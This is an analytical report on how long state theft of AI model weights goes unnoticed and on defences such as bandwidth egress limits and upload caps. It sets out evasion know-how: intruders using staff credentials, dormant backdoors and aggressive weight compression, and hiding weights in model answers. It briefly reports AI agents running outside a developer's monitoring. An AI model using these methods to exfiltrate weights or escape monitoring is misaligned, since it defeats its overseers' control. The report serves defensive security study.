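# How long state theft of AI model weights goes undetected, and how governments learn of it

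## What is stolen, and which delays are measured

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. They are stored as computer files, and anyone with those files and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. Training a leading model costs a great deal and copying one costs very little, which makes the files an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. Security specialists use the term exfiltration for copying data out of a network without permission. Exfiltration leaves the developer with its own copy of the weights, so it can carry on as before. Its staff may learn of the theft months later, or from a government, or never.

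### The files and where copies sit

A language model produces text by running its input through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the numbers used in those calculations until the answers are good, and the finished numbers are the weights. The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect weights. It focused on them because they embody everything a developer has spent on data, algorithms and computing. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old.

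A thief doesn't pay that bill, but still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An intruder might work out the architecture from the weights. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring by the company that built it.

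The size of a model's files depends on the number of weights and the space each one takes. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, about as much as 500 feature films at four gigabytes each. At one byte per weight, it fills one terabyte. In 2024, RAND put the size of frontier models (the most capable at the time) in the terabyte range and expected it to grow substantially. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the number of weights in their leading models, so outsiders can only estimate the current size. Large files help the defender because a large transfer is easier to notice or block than a small one.

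Every developer keeps more than one copy of its model's weights. RAND lists five settings that need protection: the clusters that train the model, the research systems on which staff modify it, the machines that run it for the company's own use, the servers that answer customers, and installations at other organisations that run the model themselves. The customer-facing servers have to be online all the time, which limits how far a company can isolate them. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems, and lists stray, less secure copies as one way to get around a company's main defences. Scattered copies also make theft harder to detect, because a log of access to central storage will not show that someone copied the weights from a customer-facing server.

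Copying a file of model weights only reads it and leaves it unchanged, so the model goes on answering customers and a check against a known good version finds no difference. Damage is much easier to notice. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an incident that month in which AI agents on a sensitive computing cluster were running outside the company's monitoring, and staff found out because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs.

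### Security levels, and where developers stand

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level for each. A system meets a level if it can probably withstand the matching class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateur attempts | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2, professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers, capable groups making a modest effort |
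| SL3 | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | OC4, standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, making a rare and very expensive effort |

States first appear at SL4 on RAND's scale. RAND calls an operation "standard" if a leading institution can carry out more than a hundred like it a year, so a developer need not be an exceptional target to face one. Of the 38 attack methods in the study, eight were probably infeasible for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

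RAND's security levels cover detection as well as prevention. The measures it recommends at SL3 include automated detection of unusual activity, decoys and frequent searches for signs of compromise. RAND adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store, and hardware protection for the monitoring logs, only at SL4. A developer at SL3 may therefore fail to stop a state and then have only the records that the intruder left intact.

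On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has studied the two companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same placing as Faisal, but Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both companies below level 3. All these accounts rely on the *Financial Times* report, which Reuters could not independently verify.

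Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact ratings, because an outsider cannot inspect a company's logs or test its access controls, but it weakens the conclusion about states much less. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* excludes sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days (software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about), from the scope of the company's protections. It adds that no frontier developer currently protects against such attackers. Since SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, their exclusion is also consistent with a rating slightly below level 3.

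An earlier essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, similarly judged that frontier developers are at roughly SL3, but it credited Anthropic with some measures from higher up the scale. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits outbound bandwidth, though it does so in the network, and SL4 requires the limit to be in hardware. An egress limit like this caps how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which matters for detection because copying the weights then takes longer.

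### Five moments and three delays

People who ask how long a theft went undetected may have quite different intervals in mind. Five moments are enough to keep them apart:

- *Entry*: the intruder first gains access to the developer's network.
- *Completed copy*: the last of the weights has left the developer's control.
- *First alert*: a monitoring system or a person raises a signal, and nobody has yet established what it means.
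- *Recognition*: responders conclude that a theft has happened and know what the thief took.
- *Government knowledge*: a responsible agency knows of the theft, whether or not the victim does.

Entry comes before the completed copy, and an alert comes before recognition, but the order can otherwise vary. If the first alert arrives during the copying, responders who act on it may prevent the theft.

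Dwell time runs from entry to the discovery of the intrusion. That discovery falls between the first alert and recognition, since responders often know that someone broke in before they know what was taken. Detection lag runs from the completed copy to recognition by the victim. Government lag runs from the completed copy to government knowledge. Attribution, or establishing who carried out the intrusion, has no fixed place in the sequence. An agency that learns of a theft by watching the thief will know the culprit from the start, while the victim may never learn who it was.

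An invented case shows how far the three delays can diverge.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 January | Entry: an intruder begins using an engineer's account |
| 9 March | Completed copy: the last of the weights leaves the network |
| 20 April | First alert: a monitoring tool flags the account for logging in at odd hours |
| 3 May | Responders confirm an intrusion and shut the account. The storage logs for March have expired, and they conclude that the intruder read only email |
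| 1 June | Government knowledge: an intelligence agency intercepts messages about running the stolen model |
| 15 October | The agency informs the developer |
| 30 November | Recognition: responders reopen the case and establish that the weights were in the stolen data |

Dwell time here is 111 days, from 12 January to 3 May. Detection lag is 266 days, from 9 March to 30 November. Government lag is 84 days, from 9 March to 1 June, so the government learned of the theft 182 days before the victim did.

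In May the developer could truthfully have announced that it had found and removed an intruder in under four months. Security firms usually publish statistics on dwell time, which would record this case as 111 days and omit the longer detection lag. The alert of 20 April led to the intruder's removal, but by then the copy had been complete for six weeks. Much of the detection lag had nothing to do with the developer's monitoring. If the agency had passed on its information on 1 June and the responders had still needed 46 days, recognition would have come on 17 July, for a lag of 130 days. The agency's delay in sharing the information added another 136 days.

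### Whether a confirmed case exists

As of early December 2026, no government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier developer's weights. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled. The first was a Meta model in 2023, and the second was a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in early 2024. Both leaks were discovered because someone had put the files online, which a state that wants to use a model secretly has no reason to do.

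There is plenty of evidence that spies and intruders are interested in these companies. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more of them. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles monitoring its own staff.

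In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, then among its most capable. They took no weights, but the case shows a delay that was nearly all in detection. The route had been open for several weeks before an outside tip alerted Anthropic, which then contained the problem within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

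Public accusations by the US government have mostly concerned distillation, in which a copyist collects a model's answers and trains a different model on them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes a warning about distillation from three US security agencies. A thief of weights takes the original model itself, and can do so without sending it any questions that the developer might log.

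The lack of a confirmed theft is stronger evidence that none has happened if a theft would probably have become public. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the news, that some state has already stolen frontier weights, and let *c* be the probability that such a theft would have been publicly confirmed by now. Without confirmation, the probability of a theft is *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*). Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 20%. The lack of confirmation then lowers the probability to about 2% if *c* is 90%, but only to about 18% if *c* is 10%.

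The second case looks closer to the truth. Confirmation requires somebody to detect the theft, work out what was taken, and choose to disclose it publicly. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most advanced persistent threats, the long and skilled intrusions typical of states, last for years before anyone discovers them. Outsiders cannot check the experts' testimony because the cases are secret, but it covers only operations that somebody detected.

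The small number of reported thefts could also mean that few have happened. Terabytes of data are hard to move without a trace, and people who know about these companies' security do talk to reporters, as the December story in the *Financial Times* shows. States may also have had less need to steal weights while they could use distillation, which means training their own models on another model's answers. That last reason is getting weaker. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the company's prediction that theft will become more attractive as developers verify customers more strictly and make distillation harder. If so, the small number of reported thefts up to 2026 would be weak evidence about later years.

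## How long state intrusions have gone unnoticed

No state theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed, so the closest evidence on delays comes from state intrusions into other organisations. The spies investigators found in 2025 had typically been inside the network for about four months, and some for years. These figures, known as dwell times, cover only the intrusions that were discovered.

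### Two weeks overall, four months for spies

Organisations often call in a specialist firm after an intrusion, and those firms see many cases that never reach the news. Mandiant, a firm owned by Google, publishes yearly statistics on its investigations. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigation and covers targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Technology companies were the largest group of victims, at 17% of investigations, followed by financial companies at 14.6%. The sample excludes companies that dealt with an intruder on their own or hired a competitor.

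| Cases investigated in 2025 | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| All cases | 14 days |
| The victim noticed the intrusion itself | 9 days |
| An outsider told the victim | 25 days |
| The attacker told the victim | 7 days |
| Ransomware | 9 days |
| Espionage | 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers | 122 days |

Victims noticed the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases. Outsiders such as police forces and security companies told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. Outsiders mostly report the harder cases, which the victim's own monitoring has missed, so the gap between 9 and 25 days doesn't mean that they are slow.

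The North Korean workers get hired under false or stolen identities and earn money for the regime. Several kept their jobs for more than a year before their employers found out.

The overall median is so much lower than the espionage figure partly because it includes ransomware cases, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. Criminals can't collect a ransom from a victim who doesn't know about the attack, and in 44% of ransomware cases the victim first learned of it from them. In another 10% of all investigations, criminals stole data and used it for extortion, which also requires them to contact the victim. These attacks come to light quickly, which lowers the overall median.

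Ransomware explains only part of the difference. It accounted for 13% of Mandiant's investigations, and victims discovered 59% of the other intrusions within 30 days. Without ransomware, the median would still be between 8 and 30 days. Most intruders are easier to catch than spies. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the findings, describes criminal groups that aim for immediate impact and espionage groups that aim to keep their access, so a single median is a poor guide to how long either kind of intrusion goes unnoticed.

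The overall median time to detection fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024, before rising to 14. In 2011, 94% of victims learned of the intrusion from outsiders. Companies have clearly become better at noticing intruders, but these figures cover all kinds of attacker, so they don't measure how much better companies have become at noticing spies. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to long espionage operations and North Korean workers. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it encountered in 2025, twice their share in 2024.

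### BRICKSTORM: more than a year on average

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of intrusions in the United States that went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. The intruders used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that let them return to a machine at will. The victims included law firms, software providers and technology companies. Google's analysts suspect a link to China. They first attributed the campaign to a group they call UNC5221 and closely related groups, and later to a group they call UNC6201.

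The intruders worked mainly from network appliances and from the servers that manage virtual machines. Ordinary security software doesn't run on many of these devices, and companies often leave them out of their inventories and central logs. The intruders also used real staff credentials, which made much of their activity look like normal administration. In several cases they logged in to a company's internal code store and downloaded whole repositories. Of everything they did, this most resembles stealing model weights, because they copied a valuable technical asset and left the original in place.

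Several victims discovered BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups for it. In some cases the program was already gone from the live systems and only an old backup image showed it had been there, so a company that kept no backups of its appliances might have found nothing.

Investigators often couldn't establish how or when the intruders had first got in, because the logs from that time no longer existed. According to Mandiant, many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money, and even the 360 days of logs that others keep would not cover the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, measured at 393 days. The true average may be longer, because investigators can count only from the earliest surviving evidence.

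The date of discovery can also mislead. At one victim, Yoder and colleagues found a copy of BRICKSTORM the intruders had installed after the investigation began, with a timer that kept it silent for months. If the responders had missed it, they would have declared the intrusion over while the intruders still had a way in.

The 393-day figure is a mean, which a few very long intrusions can raise, so it isn't directly comparable with the espionage median of 122 days. Besides BRICKSTORM, Mandiant describes three other campaigns by suspected state groups, including one against telecommunications networks and one against aerospace and defence companies. In all four, the intruders posed as legitimate users and stayed in some networks for several years.

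### NXP: discovery through another victim

A group called Chimera was inside the network of the Dutch chipmaker NXP from late 2017 to early 2020. It read employees' communications and took chip designs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) lists China as the suspected sponsor. The public accounts of the case rely on an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC.

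Chimera's intrusion at NXP was discovered through an attack on another company. In September 2019 hackers got into the reservation systems of the Dutch airline Transavia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*. Van Gerven, writing for the technology site Bits&Chips, reports that investigators from the security firm Fox-IT noticed connections coming from NXP's internet addresses. They then helped NXP remove the intruders. NXP's own monitoring had apparently missed the hackers for more than two years, and they might have stayed longer if they had not attacked the airline. Innovation Origins' *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years long grip on Dutch chip giant* adds that the group had also targeted seven Taiwanese chip companies.

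Outsiders still don't know which designs Chimera took. It stole large amounts of data over the two years, so when NXP learned of the intrusion, some files may have been gone for most of that time and others for only a few weeks. NXP mentioned the breach in its annual reports and wrote that it expected no material effect on its business. NRC published its story in November 2023, nearly four years after NXP discovered the intrusion.

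Investigators can trace intruders from one victim to another only if the intruders reuse something. Yoder and colleagues found no case in which the BRICKSTORM intruders used the same internet domain to control the program at two victims. Fox-IT's discovery therefore depended on a connection that a more careful group would not have left.

### What the catalogues of Chinese cases record

A large collection of cases would be better evidence than two examples if it recorded when each victim found out. Heiding and Inglis's *Foreign Affairs* essay *America's Endangered AI* (2026) cites a catalogue, compiled at Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, of more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. The essay doesn't say how long victims took to discover them.

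It also does not give them for the two companies it describes. Chinese hackers broke into the Canadian telecommunications company Nortel in 2004, and Nortel declared bankruptcy in 2009. The Chinese manufacturer Sinovel stole American Superconductor's wind turbine control software in 2011 and later sold turbines containing it in the United States. Customers and competitors can inspect turbines that contain stolen software, which gives the victim another chance to discover the theft. The victim would not have that chance if a state ran a stolen AI model in a closed data centre.

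CSIS, a Washington think tank, counted 104 reported instances of Chinese cyber-espionage over ten years. It also sorted a broader set of cases by who carried them out and what they were after. No public catalogue appears to record how long each theft went undetected. Compiling one would be difficult because victims often lose the logs that would show when the data was copied.

The catalogues can't provide a detection rate either. *America's Endangered AI* states that the United States failed to protect its assets in all 300 incidents, but it lists only thefts that succeeded and were noticed. The 300 incidents amount to about ten a year, far fewer than the hundred-plus standard operations that RAND thinks one leading institution can carry out each year. The comparison is rough, since many operations target governments and the catalogue includes only severe cases. Even so, most operations probably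 never appear in such a catalogue.

### From dwell time to detection lag

A developer that has lost its weights needs to know the detection lag, which can differ greatly from the dwell time. Suppose that the intruder finishes copying *t* days after entry, that the victim discovers the intrusion *d* days after entry, and that responders need another *r* days to establish that the weights are gone. Then:

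detection lag = *d* − *t* + *r*

In the invented case of 2027, *d* was 111 days, *t* was 56 and *r* was 211, which gives the lag of 266 days.

The espionage median of 122 days is a value of *d*, but the lag also depends on when the intruder finishes copying and how long responders take to recognise the theft after discovering the intrusion. If copying ends on day 30 and responders recognise the theft as soon as they discover the intrusion, the lag is 92 days. If copying ends on day 115 instead, the lag is a week. If it ends on day 30 but responders need another three months to recognise the theft, the lag is about 182 days.

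Many of the intrusions behind Mandiant's statistics may not have involved theft. Mandiant found evidence of stolen data in 40% of its investigations. In the other 60%, the intruders either took nothing or left no evidence of theft, and investigators can't always tell which. At one client, the logs showed all traffic to the cloud from one part of the network as coming from a single address, so investigators couldn't separate the compromised machines' traffic from everyone else's. An AI developer in this position may have to treat its weights as stolen without ever establishing that they were, in which case *r* would have no end.

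### The intrusions that nobody finds

Suppose states break into 100 companies. Fifty discover the intruder, after a median of 100 days, and the other fifty never do. A security firm that investigates all the known cases will correctly report a median of 100 days for those cases, but only 25 of the 100 companies will have discovered their intruder by day 100.

The same reasoning applies to the real espionage median of 122 days. Half of the discovered cases were discovered within that time, so the share of *all* intrusions discovered by then is half the share that is ever discovered.

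| Share of intrusions ever discovered | Discovered within 122 days | Discovered later | Never discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |

Every row of the table would produce the same published median of 122 days. In the bottom row, the typical victim never finds out.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because we can't tell from the discovered cases how many others there are. One reason to doubt the top row is that in 34% of Mandiant's cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from an outsider. Some of those victims would presumably have noticed later without help, but others would not, and there must be similar intrusions that no outsider found. The intrusion at NXP would have been one of them if Fox-IT had not been working for an airline.

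The bias can also make detection appear to worsen when it has improved. Suppose a new scanning tool reveals 30 of the 50 hidden intrusions in the example, each after 700 days. The companies now know of 80 intrusions instead of 50, but the published median rises above 100 days. A similar effect may have contributed to the increase from 11 to 14 days in 2025, since investigators were uncovering old BRICKSTORM intrusions that year.

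A smaller bias works in the other direction. A company that catches a spy on the second day may never hire an outside firm, so the sample also omits some of the quickest discoveries. This could make the published median too long for discovered intrusions, but it doesn't affect how long undiscovered ones last.

RAND judges that most advanced persistent threats last for years, longer than the four-month median Mandiant reports for espionage. The two sources probably cover different groups of cases. Mandiant's espionage cases range from long campaigns to intrusions that victims caught early. In the summer of 2025, for example, one suspected Chinese group got into organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software, and investigators mostly saw it exploring the network and securing its access.

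The BRICKSTORM and NXP intrusions are closer parallels to a planned theft of weights, because the intruders wanted technology and were prepared to wait. Both lasted more than a year. They are well known partly because they lasted so long, which makes them unrepresentative of discovered cases, but intrusions that are still hidden could be even longer. A year is therefore a more sensible starting assumption than four months for how long a determined state would go unnoticed inside a company.

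### How AI developers differ

A leading AI developer would probably face more skilled intruders than the average victim in these statistics did, because few companies have anything as valuable to steal. OpenAI and Anthropic are both rated at about SL3, and neither is ready for such intruders. *America's Endangered AI* blames Silicon Valley's preference for speed over security. Fast growth also makes it harder to keep track of equipment. Mandiant finds that when parts of a growing organisation set up systems without involving the security team, those systems often lack monitoring and don't appear in any inventory. A company adding data centres as quickly as it can is at obvious risk of this.

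Detection time also depends on what the thief wants. A spy who wants to read executives' email has to stay in the network as long as the email is useful, and every extra day gives the victim another chance to notice. A thief who wants the weights can leave once the copy is complete, after which the victim can find evidence only in logs and backups. If the intruder leaves 40 days after entry and the company keeps its logs for 90 days, the last log of the intrusion disappears on day 130. A short intrusion could therefore go undetected for a very long time. However, models soon become outdated, so a state that wants each new version has to stay or come back, and it risks discovery each time.

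Spies can sometimes get hired instead of breaking in. The North Korean workers went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, and Anthropic has reported job applicants with false identities. But the workers may be an imperfect guide to how long weight theft would go unnoticed, because someone who does the job and collects the salary gives an employer little reason for suspicion, while an employee who copies the weights has to do something unusual at least once.

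Developers have some advantages that most of the companies in the record lacked. They can afford large security teams, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have hired from US intelligence. They also know exactly which files a thief would want. NXP had many designs to protect, and employees at any technology company download code every day for work. Far fewer people need to copy a complete set of weights, so a developer can investigate every attempt.

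Anthropic reportedly requires several employees, each with a separate key, to approve access to its most sensitive weights, according to *America's Endangered AI*. One person's stolen login was often enough for the BRICKSTORM intruders. Under Anthropic's rule, an intruder with one engineer's login would also need approval from that engineer's colleagues, any of whom might question the request. But the rule doesn't protect every copy, because the servers that answer customers need the weights all day without anyone's approval.

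The size of the weight files may help most with detection, because an intruder has to move terabytes through connections that the developer can measure and limit. The BRICKSTORM intruders, by contrast, could take a code repository as an ordinary compressed download, which hardly stands out in a company's daily traffic.

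## File size, outbound bandwidth and the time available to notice

If moving the weights out of a network takes long enough, staff may notice the transfer and stop it, leaving the intruder with part of a file instead of a working model. The time staff have depends on the size of the file, how far an intruder can compress it and how fast data can leave the network.

### Transfer time

The shortest time in which a file can leave a network is

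T = S / (c × r)

where *S* is the size of the file in bits, *c* is the factor by which compression shrinks it, and *r* is the rate at which data leaves, in bits per second. (In the formula for detection lag, *r* stood for the responders' time. Here it is a rate.) For a model with one trillion weights at one byte each, *S* is 8 × 10^12 bits.

| Rate | Uncompressed | Compressed fourfold |
|---|---|---|
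| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days |

A single server in a data centre often has a 10 Gbit/s connection. Many homes have 100 Mbit/s, and 1 Mbit/s is too slow to stream a high-definition film. Storing each weight in two bytes would double every figure in the table.

Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage, 122 days, is longer than all of these transfer times. Even at 1 Mbit/s, an intruder who began copying on the first day would finish a month before the median discovery. To stretch the transfer to 122 days, the developer would have to limit the rate to about 0.76 Mbit/s, or 0.19 Mbit/s if the intruder compressed the file fourfold.

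For a rough estimate, suppose that a company is equally likely to discover an intruder on any given day, and that it discovers half of them within 122 days. The daily chance is then about 0.6%. The company would discover the intruder before the transfer ended in 41% of cases if the transfer took 93 days, 12% if it took 23 days, and 0.5% if it took 22 hours. These odds are too high in that the 122-day median leaves out intrusions that nobody ever discovered. But they may be too low in that a steady outflow of data is itself a warning sign, and many of Mandiant's clients had no reason to watch for one. A developer that relies on its general security monitoring would still lose the weights more often than not, so it needs an alarm on the outflow itself.

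### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

A fast theft can be over before anyone stops it. If an alert arrives two minutes into a 13-minute transfer, the engineer on duty has 11 minutes to read it, decide whether it is real and cut the connection. An automatic block could act sooner, but it would sometimes cut off customers by mistake, which gives the company a reason to make it less sensitive. An egress limit prevents this kind of theft, because nobody can take a terabyte in minutes through a connection that carries only 1 Mbit/s, however many of the servers they control.

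An *intermediate* theft takes days or weeks. The egress limit gives responders some chance of interrupting it but doesn't prevent it. In the invented case of 2027, responders took 13 days from the first alert to confirm the intrusion. At that speed, they could interrupt a 93-day transfer if the alert came in the first 80 days, but not a 22-hour transfer.

A *slow* theft takes so long that the model is outdated by the time the last of it arrives. If two years is long enough, the outbound limit for the model in the table would be about 0.13 Mbit/s without compression. That limit would give the developer some protection even if its alarms failed completely. But an outdated model can still be dangerous. A state that wants to match the leading developers gains little from a two-year-old model, but one that wants help with cyberattacks, without the developer's safeguards, may gain a lot.

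The limit has to apply to the combined traffic leaving the protected systems, because a thousand servers each allowed 1 Mbit/s can together send 1 Gbit/s, enough to move a terabyte in just over two hours. The limit also needs some room for busy periods. For example, an allowance that refills at a steady rate can let traffic rise sharply for a few minutes while the daily total stays fixed. At an average of 1 Mbit/s, that total is 10.8 gigabytes, about 1% of the file.

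### Why text needs little bandwidth

Egress limits are practical because a language model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A 500-word answer takes up about three kilobytes, so a terabyte would hold more than 300 million of them.

In early 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes per word, that is 600 gigabytes a day, or an average of 56 Mbit/s, which a good home connection could have carried. An intruder using all of that bandwidth could send out a one-terabyte file in 40 hours, but would soon be noticed because customers would stop getting answers. An intruder using a tenth of it would need only 17 days. OpenAI's output has presumably grown a lot since then, and the limit on outbound bandwidth would have to grow with it.

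A stricter version of the idea caps the total data sent instead of the rate. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed adding up the data a model's servers need to send out over the model's lifetime. If that total is smaller than the weights, the developer can cap uploads there, and the complete file can't leave over the network even if an intruder controls every server.

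Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated the ratio of output to weights from the economics of training. Under a common rule of thumb for efficient training, a developer uses about 20 tokens of text for each weight. He argued that a company's best model will probably process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as it did in training, and perhaps fewer, because a company that expected more use would do better to spend the money on training a better model. Most of these tokens are text that the model reads, which doesn't have to leave the data centre.

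Suppose a model with one trillion weights is trained on 20 trillion tokens, processes another 20 trillion in use, and generates a tenth of those. At four bytes per token, its lifetime output is eight terabytes, eight times the size of the weights at one byte each. A cap on total outbound data would therefore not stop the weights from being stolen unless the developer could shrink the output.

Greenblatt suggested doing this with a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. Servers inside and outside the protected area would each hold a copy and use it to predict the stronger model's output. The protected servers would then send only the information needed to correct the predictions, and words the weaker model predicted confidently would take up almost no space. Fabien Roger tested the idea on small models and got below one bit per token, compared with about 32 bits for plain text.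 At one bit per token, the eight terabytes in the example would shrink to a quarter of a terabyte, and a cap would work.

Greenblatt also worked through a case for GPT-6, which was then years away. He assumed that its weights would fill 100 terabytes and that it would write a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, or 8 × 10^14 tokens. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. At one bit per token, closer to what Roger's experiment achieved, they would take up as much space as the weights, which removes the advantage. The result depends just as much on the assumed file size. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-6, but if its weights fill 10 terabytes, the output would be as large as the weights even at 0.1 bits per token.

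Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to get past a data centre's physical security. He gave about a 60% chance that limiting uploads and compressing answers would be a useful line of defence, even without a strong guarantee. He added that he was not a security expert and that AI companies have the usage figures needed for a better estimate. The 25% estimate seems reasonable for a strict cap, which depends heavily on the compression and the file size. A limit on the upload rate depends on much less, because it only has to give the alarms time to work.

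### What Anthropic has said about its limits

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave its systems, as part of its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are separate from RAND's SL3. Security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make it "very difficult" to take the weights before being detected, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

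Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes egress limits as more experimental than the other measures. Introducing them forced the company to find out what data was leaving its internal systems, which helped its detection and response. Staff who know what normal traffic looks like have a better chance of spotting a theft, whatever the limit is. Anthropic also said that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that egress limits were a step towards this.

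Anthropic's later descriptions of its egress limits are more modest. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says the limits make large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". Anthropic used the same words in its April report on the risks of Mythos Preview, a more capable model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still lists egress limits among the company's ten main controls, but notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten, without identifying which six.

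Anthropic doesn't give a rate in any of these descriptions or say that it has reached the goal it set in 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether taking its weights would require hours or months. One reason to withhold this information is the risk, cited in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, of telling attackers too much about its current protections. An outside auditor could check the rate without publishing it.

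### A two-month standard

One published standard includes a time limit for theft. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress in which China steals an American company's weights. It adapts RAND's five security levels to the theft of weights. A company meets a level if it has a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal its frontier weights in under two months.

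At about 1.5 Mbit/s, transferring the one-terabyte model would take two months. Dean notes that this rate depends on the model's size, so a company that switched to a model half as large would have to halve its bandwidth limit to keep the same protection. He thinks the main challenge in reaching the third level is restricting the high-bandwidth connections out of data centres.

A fixed time makes the standard easier to test than a promise to make theft "difficult", but two months is short compared with how long states stay in networks. In Dean's table, attackers at the fourth level run operations that last a year, and those at the fifth run operations that last several years. A company could meet the standard and still lose its weights in the third month. Two months would be enough only if the company could count on noticing the transfer within that time, but the BRICKSTORM intruders went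 unnoticed for an average of 393 days.

Dean has a separate scale for algorithmic secrets, the research insights behind a model, because the most important ones fit into a few kilobytes. No practical limit on outbound data could prevent a file that small from being stolen.

### What weakens the limit

Compression is the most direct threat, because *T* falls in proportion to *c*. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100, which could cut a transfer from months to days. Those factors are relative to weights stored in two bytes each. The model in the table already uses one byte per weight, so the same results would shorten its transfer by a factor of 8 to 50, from 93 days at 1 Mbit/s to between 2 and 12 days.

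The evidence is better for the lower end of that range. At roughly 16-fold compression, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, down from 56.5%. A model with 7 billion weights fell much further, from 70.5% to 48.5%, at about tenfold compression, though Brown and colleagues spent less effort restoring it. Their case for compression beyond 100-fold rests on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, and they didn't fully test how well that model still worked. Leading models are far larger than any of these, but a developer that sets its limit by assuming fourfold compression is still taking a risk.

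Brown and colleagues tested three defences that change the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made its weights only 3–10% harder to compress, which would add about a day to a 12-day transfer. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together, looked less secure because an attacker can undo much of the rearrangement. They favoured a hidden mark that records where and when a copy originated, which helps trace a theft afterwards but doesn't slow it down. They also recommended strict upload limits, the only one of these measures that would add much time.

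A model that produces more than text also needs a looser egress limit. Brown and colleagues estimate that ten pages of text a day takes 0.24 megabits per user, while half an hour of video takes 9,000. A limit high enough for video would hardly slow a thief down. The researchers suggest separating the language model from the servers that assemble pictures and sound for users, so that the model's own servers can keep a much lower limit. This would also help against an intruder who hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers, because the limit caps how much data the answers can carry.

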